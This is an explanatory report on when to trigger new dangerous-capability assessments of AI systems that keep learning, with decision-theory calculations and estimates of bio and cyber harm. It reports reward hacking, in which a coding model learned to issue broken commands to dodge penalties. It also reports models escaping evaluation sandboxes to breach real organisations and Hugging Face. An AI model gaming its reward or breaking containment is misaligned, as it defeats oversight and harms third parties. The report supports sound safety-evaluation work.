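# How readily to trigger a new dangerous-capability assessment of an AI system that keeps learning

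## Why a learning system needs retesting, and what has to be decided

Developers of the most advanced AI systems test them before release for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could lead to severe harm if misused, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer uses the results to decide what safeguards the system needs, such as filters on its answers or limits on who may use it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. Its staff assemble tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability, define a level of ability at which misuse could occur, and work out what score on the tasks corresponds to that level. If the system scores lower, the company can argue that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm and so needs no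 special safeguards against it.

That argument covers the system as it was when tested. Some systems change afterwards, because they store what they learn in use or because their developers keep training them, and the argument then goes out of date. A new round of tests would bring it up to date, but thorough tests are slow and expensive, and cheap ones are often wrong. Someone therefore has to decide how much time must pass, or how strong a warning sign must be, to justify a thorough test.

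### How a system gains ability after release

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron influences the others. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same during ordinary use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job, for example, doesn't change its weights.

Stored memory gets around this limit. The software around the model saves text during use and adds the relevant parts to the model's input when a later task begins. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. The Projects feature of Cursor, a rival programming tool, keeps a shared record over months of work and hands out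 tasks to thousands of subordinate agents, according to the French report *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*. A system can also save skills, which are scripts or written procedures that worked once and that it can run again. A saved procedure for getting past a particular kind of network defence might add something hazardous, unlike a note that a user likes short answers.

Memory of this sort could greatly extend what a system can do. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the optimists' case that updating weights from use may be unnecessary. On this view, a model that can hold six months of working experience in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time) can learn a job without any change to its weights. A developer that ordered new tests only after retraining would miss any abilities the system gained this way.

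Further training changes the weights themselves. The best-documented research example is SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs, or large language models), which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in June 2025. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the model receives new input, such as a passage of text, and writes a "self-edit", which is training material for itself or, in some tasks, instructions for running the training. An ordinary fine-tuning step then updates the weights. In the outer loop, the updated model takes a test, and the researchers reinforce the self-edits that raised its score. Over time, the model gets better at writing material it can learn from.

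In one experiment, a model with seven billion weights answered questions about passages that it could no longer see. It got 32.7% right before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding its own notes to the training text raised the score to 39.7%, and using notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3%. After the outer loop had improved its note-writing, the small model scored 47.0% with its own notes.

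The other experiment used a model with one billion weights and visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. The researchers picked eight evaluation puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right adaptation, and had it write five self-edits for each. Of the 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) produced a model that answered correctly. Without the outer loop the figure was 20%, and without any adaptation it was zero. The 72.5% is the share of self-edits that succeeded on a hand-picked set of puzzles, although a 2026 opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint describes the model as going from solving no puzzles to solving over 70% of them.

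The zero matters for retesting because a release test of the unadapted model would have found no ability on these puzzles, although brief training on a few examples brought it out. The puzzles are harmless, and the selection favoured success, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often a hazardous ability would appear this way. As the researchers applied one edit after another, the model's accuracy on earlier passages also gradually declined, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The column in Mint raises the possibility that a model's trained safety guardrails fade in the same way, which would make a system more dangerous even if it learned nothing new.

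Newer methods change a model's weights without a training step. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), posted in November 2026 by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, describes a model with 27 billion weights that edits some of them directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions reported under that protocol, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. The newspaper found no independent replication. It also describes an earlier MIT demonstration in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a large model, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. If that result holds up, the size of an update is a poor guide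 to how much ability it adds.

### What commercial systems did in late 2026

The large laboratories' flagship models did not yet learn in this way. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new releases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of each other, all numbered or named versions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with a knowledge cutoff of June, so its training data ended about five months before its release. The Mint columnist, a technology lawyer, also assumes that developers freeze the weights at release. He expects this to change and suspects that safety concerns are holding the laboratories back. He adds that regulators who judge a model by its size or training compute would overlook a small model that had learned a great deal in use.

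Some specialised products had already begun learning from use after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains Composer, its own coding model, by reinforcement learning on real customers' work. (Cursor's owner, SpaceX, renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) The company collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into a reward signal and adjusts all the model's weights. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, the team runs coding evaluations to check that nothing has become significantly worse. The post mentions no test for dangerous capabilities.

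The measured gains were small. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The same process also unintentionally taught Composer to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because the team had been discarding examples with invalid commands and Composer could escape the penalty that way. The engineers corrected the reward. The case is mild, but the change came from customers' ordinary use of the product, and the engineers had to find it after it had happened.

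Other firms sell the same kind of retraining as a service. Trajectory, a startup that retrains openly available models on its clients' feedback, has raised $45 million, and its users include the legal AI company Harvey, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*.

Much of this commercial learning still happens in batches. *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a guide from the software company Snowflake, distinguishes continuous training, in which each run produces an identifiable version that staff can examine before it replaces the old one, from online learning, in which the model updates with every new observation. Composer's five-hour cycle is a form of batch learning, so each version can be tested before release. But a thorough hazard assessment can't be fitted in before every release, so the developer has to choose which versions get one. Stored memory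 has no equivalent point for testing, because it grows with every session.

### The choice and its four outcomes

A *capability threshold* is a level of hazardous ability, fixed in advance, above which a system needs stronger safeguards. Where to set these thresholds is still a research question. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. A *crossing* is the moment a system's real ability first exceeds a capability threshold, whether or not anyone notices.

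Two kinds of test can reveal a crossing. A *full assessment* is the complete set of dangerous-capability tests, along with the expert work and analysis needed to support a decision on safeguards. A *probe* is a cheap, mostly automated test that the developer runs often to see whether the system needs a full assessment. Both can be wrong, so each has a *hit rate*, the chance that it reports a crossing when one has happened, and a *false-alarm rate*, the chance that it reports a crossing when none has happened.

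A *trigger* is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires a full assessment when its condition is met. The condition may be a date, or a probe result at or above some level, called the *cutoff*. *Trigger sensitivity* is how readily the trigger fires. (In statistics, "sensitivity" instead means the hit rate.) At any given time there are four possible cases, depending on whether the developer orders a full assessment and whether the system has crossed the threshold.

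| | The system has crossed | The system is still below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Full assessment** | The assessment will probably find the crossing, and the developer raises safeguards | The developer pays for a test it did not need, and may raise safeguards on a false report |
| **No full assessment** | The system stays in use with safeguards too weak for it | Nothing is lost |

The developer has to decide whether to run a full assessment without knowing whether the system has crossed the threshold. It can therefore miss a crossing or run an unnecessary assessment, and a more sensitive trigger makes the first mistake less common and the second more common. Suppose the trigger fires when the system completes at least twelve of the probe's twenty tasks. If the developer lowers the cutoff to ten, scores of ten and eleven also fire the trigger. Some of those scores come from systems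 that have crossed the threshold but had a poor run, so the developer misses fewer crossings. Others come from systems below the threshold that had a lucky run, and these lead to unnecessary assessments. Raising the cutoff has the opposite effects. A trigger that fired every month would leave no crossing untested, but nearly all of its assessments would be unnecessary. The developer can reduce both mistakes at once with a better probe, but not by moving the cutoff on the same one.

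### A worked example

How readily the trigger should fire depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how often it occurs. The table uses the example of a company that operates one learning system with one capability threshold. All its numbers are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Cost of a full assessment | $0.5 million |
| Hit rate of a full assessment | 0.8 |
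| False-alarm rate of a full assessment | 0.05 |
| Scheduled full assessments | every six months |
| Hit rate of the monthly probe | 0.9 |
| False-alarm rate of the monthly probe | 0.1 |
| Crossing rate | 0.5% a month |
| Delay harm | $10 million a month |
| Cost of extra safeguards | $5 million |

The *crossing rate* is the chance per month that a system below the threshold crosses it. *Delay harm* is the expected harm per month while a crossing is undiscovered and safeguards have not been raised. Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, so a 1% monthly chance of a $1 billion disaster counts the same as a steady loss of $10 million a month. The cheap probe has a higher hit rate than the full assessment because the company has set it to trigger easily, which also makes its false-alarm rate twice as high.

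The example also assumes, for simplicity, that the crossing rate is constant and that a system stays above the threshold once it has crossed. A large retraining run would presumably raise the rate for a while, and the forgetting in the SEAL experiments suggests that abilities can decline.

With these figures, if the company had no probe, a crossing on the day after a scheduled assessment would go undetected for six months, at an expected cost of $60 million. The next assessment would then have a one-in-five chance of missing it. Twelve monthly probes, however, set off an average of 1.2 false alarms for a system that stays below the threshold all year. If each alarm leads to a full assessment, that adds $0.6 million to the $1 million the company already spends on the two scheduled ones. Every assessment also has a one-in-twenty chance of a false report that leads to $5 million of unneeded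 safeguards. One month of undiscovered crossing costs as much as twenty full assessments, which is a reason to use a trigger that fires readily. But a system below the threshold has only a one-in-200 chance of crossing in any given month, so most of the tests set off by such a trigger will find nothing.

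## What a full assessment costs, and what a late discovery costs

The worked example used invented figures for the price of a full assessment ($0.5 million) and for delay harm ($10 million a month). Developers and researchers have described how much time and how many people their tests take, which provides some evidence for checking the assessment price. Delay harm concerns disasters that have mostly never happened, so published estimates of it rely largely on expert judgement, and the top of an estimate's range is often more than a hundred times the bottom.

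### How long the tests take

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, describes three kinds of assessment. The one that requires the fewest resources is the relative capability assessment, which compares a system's scores on standard benchmarks with those of an earlier system the developer has judged safe. It is mostly automated and takes days. If the new system is clearly weaker than the old one, the developer can stop there. But benchmark scores are only loosely connected to real harm, so a system that scores well above its predecessors may need further assessment.

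In a bottleneck assessment, experts name the steps that currently defeat most would-be attackers, such as skilled laboratory work, and testers check whether the system can get a novice past them. For a system near a capability threshold, the assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the early results are worrying. The testers run automated tests and then manual ones, analyse the results and send them to outside experts. They may also work harder on *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out a system's full ability with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning.

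A threat simulation goes further by acting out much of the harmful scenario with safe substitutes for the dangerous materials or targets. For biological weapons, evaluators could compare how well novices complete a sequence of laboratory tasks with and without the AI system. The Frontier Model Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run one for every model. It suggests running them periodically to measure risk across the field.

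For a system that keeps learning, only the relative assessment is quick enough to run often, and it could serve as a probe. A full assessment would usually be a bottleneck assessment, with an occasional threat simulation to check that the bottleneck tests measure the right thing.

To convert these durations into money, suppose twelve specialists work on a bottleneck assessment for two weeks, at $1,500 each per working day. Their time would cost $180,000. The worked example's invented price of $500,000 would leave $320,000 for outside experts, computing and repeated runs, so that price is plausible for an assessment of this kind. It would be far too low for a large threat simulation.

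Elicitation could take more work for a learning system than for a fixed one. Safety training makes a model refuse dangerous requests, which hides what it can do, so developers often test a special version that refuses less. If the deployed system is then trained further, that version no longer matches it and the developer has to build another. Some developers instead test a nearby snapshot of the model and use automated measurements to check that later changes stay small. The Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable.

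The developer must also decide whether to let the system keep learning during the test. If the developer pauses learning for two weeks, customers go without improvements. If learning continues, the result describes an old version by the time it arrives. A system on the five-hour release cycle that Cursor reported for Composer could go through 67 versions in two weeks. Some developers avoid delaying a release by adding precautionary safeguards and finishing the assessment while a limited number of people use the model. The same approach could work for a learning system, though the safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary.

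Unnecessary safeguards have drawbacks too. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an overly strict evaluation restricts useful work and can lose credibility, so that people ignore it when a real danger appears. Repeated false alarms similarly make the staff who must respond to them less attentive.

### What the most direct evidence took

The largest threat simulation published so far tested whether chatbots help novices with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic organisations. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. A group of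 76 could search the internet but not use AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off.

The participants worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instruction except in safety and how to use a chatbot. Three of the tasks made up the core of the process: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. All the materials were harmless substitutes. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, and participants attended 37 on average. In total they worked about 22,600 hours, or more than eleven years of full-time work. The researchers paid them by the hour, and at an assumed rate of $25, wages alone would have cost about $570,000, more than the worked example's price for a whole assessment.

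The trial also needed many other people. An independent statistician assigned participants to the groups, and two coordinators carried samples to assessors who did not know which group had produced them. A three-member committee decided which participants had attended enough sessions to be included in a secondary analysis. An ethics board approved the protocol, and an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered whether publishing the results would be safe.

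Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better on the cell task, at 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean that AI made people worse, to 2.6.

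Even with this much effort, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But far fewer people succeeded than expected, and at the observed success rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 440 people per group by the standard formula, nearly six times as many. A negative result from a trial like this is therefore weak evidence that a system is still below a threshold, unless the threshold requires a large effect.

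The trial also took a long time. The researchers published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. They had given participants access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out in August, so the AI under test changed during the trial. By November 2026 both companies had released several newer models. A system that learned every day would have changed far more between the first session and the published result. A developer could not use a trial this long to decide on its current safeguards, but it could use one to check its cheaper tests. For instance, if people who score well on a bottleneck test fail in the laboratory, the developer knows that the test overestimates the danger.

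### When the test itself does harm

Dangerous-capability tests can also hurt people outside the organisation that runs them. In a cyber evaluation, the developer tells a model to attack computers and relies on isolation to keep the attack inside a practice network. That isolation failed more than once in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The evaluations dated back to April, and harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

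Also in July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

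The cost of an assessment should include this risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one cyber assessment in 200 causes an incident costing $20 million. That adds $100,000 to the expected cost of each assessment, a fifth of the price in the worked example. More frequent testing also creates more chances for an incident. The systems most likely to have crossed a cyber threshold are probably also the most likely to break out of a practice network.

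A trigger for a new assessment is of little use while the developer has suspended assessments of that kind. If the system crosses a dangerous-capability threshold during the suspension, the developer will take longer to discover it. The developer can limit the harm by strengthening safeguards when the trigger fires, without waiting for the test.

### What makes a late discovery costly

Delay harm depends on how many people try to do damage with the system's help, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. If *N* is the number of attempts per month, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* the average damage from a success, the expected harm per month is *N* × *p* × *D*. Some attacks would happen without the system, so that harm has to come off:

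delay harm = (*N* × *p* × *D* with the system) − (*N* × *p* × *D* without it)

Suppose there would be two attempts a month without the system, each with a 1% chance of doing $200 million of damage. The expected harm is $4 million a month. If the system's new ability doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected harm rises to $16 million a month, so delay harm is the difference, $12 million a month. Because the factors multiply, modest increases in several of them can greatly increase the expected harm.

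Access to the system affects the number of attempts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available. Other abilities can be dangerous before release, because a well-equipped attacker might steal the weights, or a model able to act on its own might do damage inside the company. Access can be very uneven when a system learns separately for each customer. A hazardous skill stored in the memory of one law firm's system is available to that firm's staff, whereas one learned in a shared training run is available to every user.

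The new ability affects the chance of success only as far as existing safeguards let users reach it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a model to convert dangerous-capability test results and estimates of the effort needed to get past the safeguards into expected harm per year. If tricking the system into helping takes longer than its help saves, an attacker gains nothing by using it. In that case, a system could cross a capability threshold and add very little delay harm.

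The same model assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, evenly spread, so the harm doubles if the developer discovers a crossing after two months instead of one. This seems reasonable for cyber attacks, which can be quick. Making a virus takes much longer, and an attacker who needed the system's help for three months would lose most of that help if the developer discovered the crossing after one. The first month of delay might then do less harm than later ones, in which case the model would overstate the harm from short delays.

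A late discovery also does more harm when the developer cannot undo the damage. A company that runs its model on its own servers can restrict it or go back to an earlier version within hours, but it cannot take back instructions that a user has already saved. If people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot add safeguards to their copies, and the harm continues after the discovery. The Frontier Model Forum says that changing a deployment quickly helps mainly against harm that builds up gradually, since a sudden disaster may be over before anyone can respond.

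### Estimates for biological misuse

Several researchers have tried to estimate these factors for biological weapons. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers the chance that one person or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. The calculation starts with the number of people in three groups: people with laboratory doctorates in biology, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else with enough resources. It then multiplies by the share who could make a virus without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. The inputs come from past attacks, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

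Righetti compares today's risk with the risk in a future where AI has crossed two thresholds. The first is met when a randomised trial shows that AI lets an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates make an influenza virus in three months, and the second when an expert panel rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. In that future, the number of people able to make a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

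Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values each life at $8.75 million, a figure the US government's emergency agency uses to compare the costs and benefits of safety measures. At that value, the 12,000 additional deaths cost about $100 billion a year, or just over $8 billion a month. The monthly figure is more than 800 times the delay harm in the worked example, but it covers AI use worldwide and does not account for any safeguards.

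The estimate of deaths after the thresholds are crossed ranges from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a factor of about 250. Most of the uncertainty comes from how many trained biologists would try to start an epidemic and how deadly the worst epidemics would be. Testing the AI system can't settle either question. Even if a perfect assessment showed whether the thresholds had been crossed, the harm from delay would still be uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more.

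The central figures may also be too low for a cost calculation. Righetti's chart marks the median of the simulated results, but delay harm is an average, and for harms like these the average is usually well above the median because a few simulated disasters are enormous. Multiplying the report's central estimates for the chance of an epidemic (1.05%) and deaths per epidemic (2.5 million) gives about 26,000 deaths a year, nearly double the published 14,000. The higher figure is probably closer to what a developer needs.

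The Active Site trial, on which Righetti was also one of two senior authors, gives some idea of how well a real test could detect such a threshold. A ten-point rise from the 6.6% success rate without AI would multiply the odds of success by about 2.8. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 73% chance of detecting a threefold rise, so its hit rate for a ten-point rise would be somewhat lower. The worked example assumed a hit rate of 0.8. The comparison is rough because the trial used a harmless virus and split the work into separate tasks.

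Other studies have asked experts directly how likely a disaster is. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

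Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial before its results were known. The respondents included biosecurity specialists, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. They also estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the median estimate was again 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded at the core tasks, against 5% of the others.

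| Source | Event | Yearly chance without the new AI ability | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by one person or a very small group, with at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%) |
| Eleven reviewers of Righetti | The same | 0.1% (range 0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (range 0.1% to 3.3%) |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
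| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage | 0.3% (middle half of answers 0.005% to 1%) | 0.7% |

The central estimates are close but not independent. Righetti drew on a forecasting survey, and the reviewers gave their own figures after reading the report. The two surveys count accidents as well as attacks, so they should give higher figures than a model of lone attackers. Individual estimates varied far more than the table's central figures. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

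The forecasters also predicted the trial's results poorly, which is another reason for caution. Their median prediction was that 12% of people would succeed without AI and 27% with it, but the real figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The trial took tens of thousands of hours and lowered the median estimate by about a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%, while the respondents' initial estimates had differed by a factor of hundreds.

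Researchers are also working on scores that a developer could calculate for each model. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) divides a biological attack into research, procurement, building and deployment, and uses repeated random simulation to produce a score meant to resemble expected casualties per incident. Such a score would let a developer estimate the harm from a late discovery using test results, but the estimate would still depend on assumptions about how many people attempt an attack.

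### Estimates for cyber misuse

Cyber attacks happen constantly, so researchers have more data on them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from simple email fraud to espionage by powerful states. Each model estimates the expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, it divides the attack into steps from a public catalogue of hackers' tactics and multiplies the chances of getting through each step.

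The team first estimated losses without AI, then asked how each factor would change if AI could solve hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team invited, nine agreed to give estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They worked in two rounds with a discussion in between, and each had to make 50 estimates for this one kind of attack. To cover all nine kinds, the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human specialist looked for implausible answers.

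With October 2025 AI, expected losses rose in seven of the nine models. They fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the worst outcomes. On the ransomware model, where the team could compare human and simulated experts, the humans sometimes expected an increase in losses more than ten times as large. The two groups largely agreed on the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

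The more useful finding is that none of the four factors drove the increase in every model. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it raised the damage or the chance of success. A capability test measures something close to the chance of success, so a developer who estimated delay harm from that alone would miss the harm from people who become attackers because AI has made attacks easier.

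The human experts' estimates also support the concern about averages in Righetti's results. For the ransomware model, a small share of very bad outcomes pulled the average increase in losses above the range that contained the middle half of the results. A developer that used a typical outcome to estimate delay harm would underestimate it.

Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so even a small increase could be expensive. If an AI capability raised a yearly loss of $300 billion by 1%, it would add $250 million a month. Most of that cost would fall on other companies and the public rather than on the developer.

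### From the world's risk to one system

These estimates cover every attacker and every AI system in the world, but a developer needs to know the delay harm from its own system. To work that out, it has to estimate what share of the additional harm would come through its system and how much its existing safeguards already prevent. If a rival's model offers the same ability to anyone who wants it, some attackers would use that model instead, so the developer's system would contribute less of the harm.

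Righetti's figure of $100 billion a year is about $8.3 billion a month. If 10% of that came through one company's system, and the system's filters stopped 99% of the dangerous help, delay harm would be about $8.3 million a month, close to the worked example's $10 million. Both percentages are invented. If the filters stopped only 95%, delay harm would be about $42 million a month. Stronger safeguards after the discovery would prevent only part of this harm, and only that part counts as a benefit of discovering the crossing sooner.

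If delay harm varies in the same proportion as Righetti's range for yearly deaths, the $8.3 million could be anything from about $0.7 million to $180 million for each month a crossing goes undiscovered. That ranges from a little more than the cost of one full assessment to the cost of 360. The developer can do little to narrow that range, but it can measure how well its filters work by having testers try to get past them. Delay harm is five times as high if the filters are 95% effective as it is if they are 99% effective.

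## When a test result is worth its price

Suppose the company in the worked example suspects that its system has crossed the capability threshold. It can add safeguards at once for $5 million, leave the system as it is, or pay $0.5 million for a full assessment and then choose. The assessment is a bad purchase if a crossing is very unlikely, and also if one is fairly likely, because the company should then add the safeguards anyway.

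We can find those limits by holding the loss from a missed crossing at $50 million, which is five months of the example's delay harm. We assume that safeguards added now prevent all of that loss and cost $5 million whether or not the system needed them.

### How information gets its value

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) describes how to calculate what a test is worth. The decision maker first finds the best action given their current beliefs. Then, for each result the test could produce, they update their beliefs and find the best action again. A result that leaves the best action unchanged is worth nothing. Otherwise, it is worth the difference in expected outcome between the new action and the old one, under the updated beliefs. The average over all possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is the *value of information*. The test is worth buying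 if this value is greater than its price.

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* uses the example of a construction company bidding for a government contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company would like to know its rivals' lowest bid in advance. It should pay at most the difference between its expected profit if it could see that bid first and its expected profit if it couldn't. The knowledge would turn out to be useless if, for example, a rival had bid less than the company's own building costs, because the company couldn't make money on the contract either way.

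A safety test likewise has no value for the decision if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. The result might be too weak to change anyone's mind, or the developer might not be free to act on it. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model how well tests track a system's dangerous abilities. They warn that obstacles such as competition between laboratories can leave testing short of resources or stop decision makers from acting on a good estimate. A company that would leave its product unchanged even after a test found a dangerous ability, for fear of losing customers to a rival, gains nothing from the test by this measure.

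The method needs a common unit, not necessarily money, for the cost of the test and the consequences of the decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest that a clinic director choosing between two drugs could count patients cured, including those in the trial. For a consequence with no market price, such as an administrative nuisance, they suggest asking how much the decision maker would pay to avoid it. A developer could price its users' annoyance at blocked requests in the same way.

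### What a perfect test would be worth

Let *p* be the chance that the system has already crossed the threshold. If the company leaves the system as it is, its expected loss is *p* × $50 million. If it adds safeguards, it pays $5 million for certain. These amounts are equal when *p* is 10%, so without a test the company should leave the system alone if *p* is below 10% and add safeguards if *p* is above it.

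A perfect test would give the right answer immediately and every time. At the example's crossing rate of 0.5% a month, *p* is about 2% after four months. Without the test, the company would leave the system as it is and face an expected loss of $1 million. With the test, it would pay $5 million for safeguards only in the 2% of cases that need them, an average of $0.1 million, and would suffer no other loss. The *value of perfect information* is the difference, $0.9 million.

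The same subtraction works for any *p*, in millions of dollars:

- at or below 10%: 50*p* − 5*p* = 45*p*
- at or above 10%: 5 − 5*p*

The value of perfect information is the most a developer should pay for a test, because no real test can be worth more than a perfect one. At a price of $0.5 million, even a perfect test is not worth buying if the chance of a crossing is below 1.1% or above 90%. The developer can check this before it knows the real test's error rates.

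### What a real assessment is worth

At 2%, a perfect test is worth $0.9 million and the full assessment costs $0.5 million, but this doesn't show that the assessment is worth buying, because an imperfect test can be worth much less than a perfect one. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, illustrates this with an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The company expects the well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and can buy a seismic survey for $2 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth almost $4 million. The survey's results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value, but that doesn't make the survey worth half as much as perfect information. For a company that cares only about its average profit, Bickel's formula puts the survey's value at about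 $0.83 million, less than half its price.

The full assessment in the worked example has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Among 1,000 systems that each have a 2% chance of having crossed, about 20 will have crossed and about 980 will not.

| | Crossed | Still below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment reports a crossing | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Assessment reports no crossing | 4 | 931 | 935 |
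| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

After a positive report, the chance of a crossing is 16 in 65, or 24.6%. The expected loss from leaving the system as it is would be $12.31 million, so the company should spend $5 million on safeguards, for an expected saving of $7.31 million. After a negative report, the chance is 4 in 935, or 0.43%, and the expected loss is about $0.2 million. The company should then leave the system alone, as it would have done without the assessment.

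All the value therefore comes from positive reports, which have a probability of 6.5%. Multiplying that by $7.31 million gives a value of $0.475 million, which is $25,000 less than the assessment costs. On these figures the company should not buy the assessment, although a perfect test at the same price would be worth buying.

The value can also be split into what the company gains from true reports and what it loses from false ones. Each crossing that the assessment catches saves $45 million, the $50 million loss less the $5 million for safeguards. Each false report costs $5 million in safeguards that the system did not need. For any *p* up to 10%, in millions of dollars:

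value = (*p* × 0.8 × 45) − ((1 − *p*) × 0.05 × 5)

At 2% this is 0.72 − 0.245, or 0.475 again. Only one in twenty assessments of a safe system gives a false alarm, but safe systems are so much more common that false alarms take away a third of the gain. Halving the false-alarm rate would add about $0.12 million to the value, more than the $0.09 million from raising the hit rate to 0.9. Either improvement would make the assessment worth its price.

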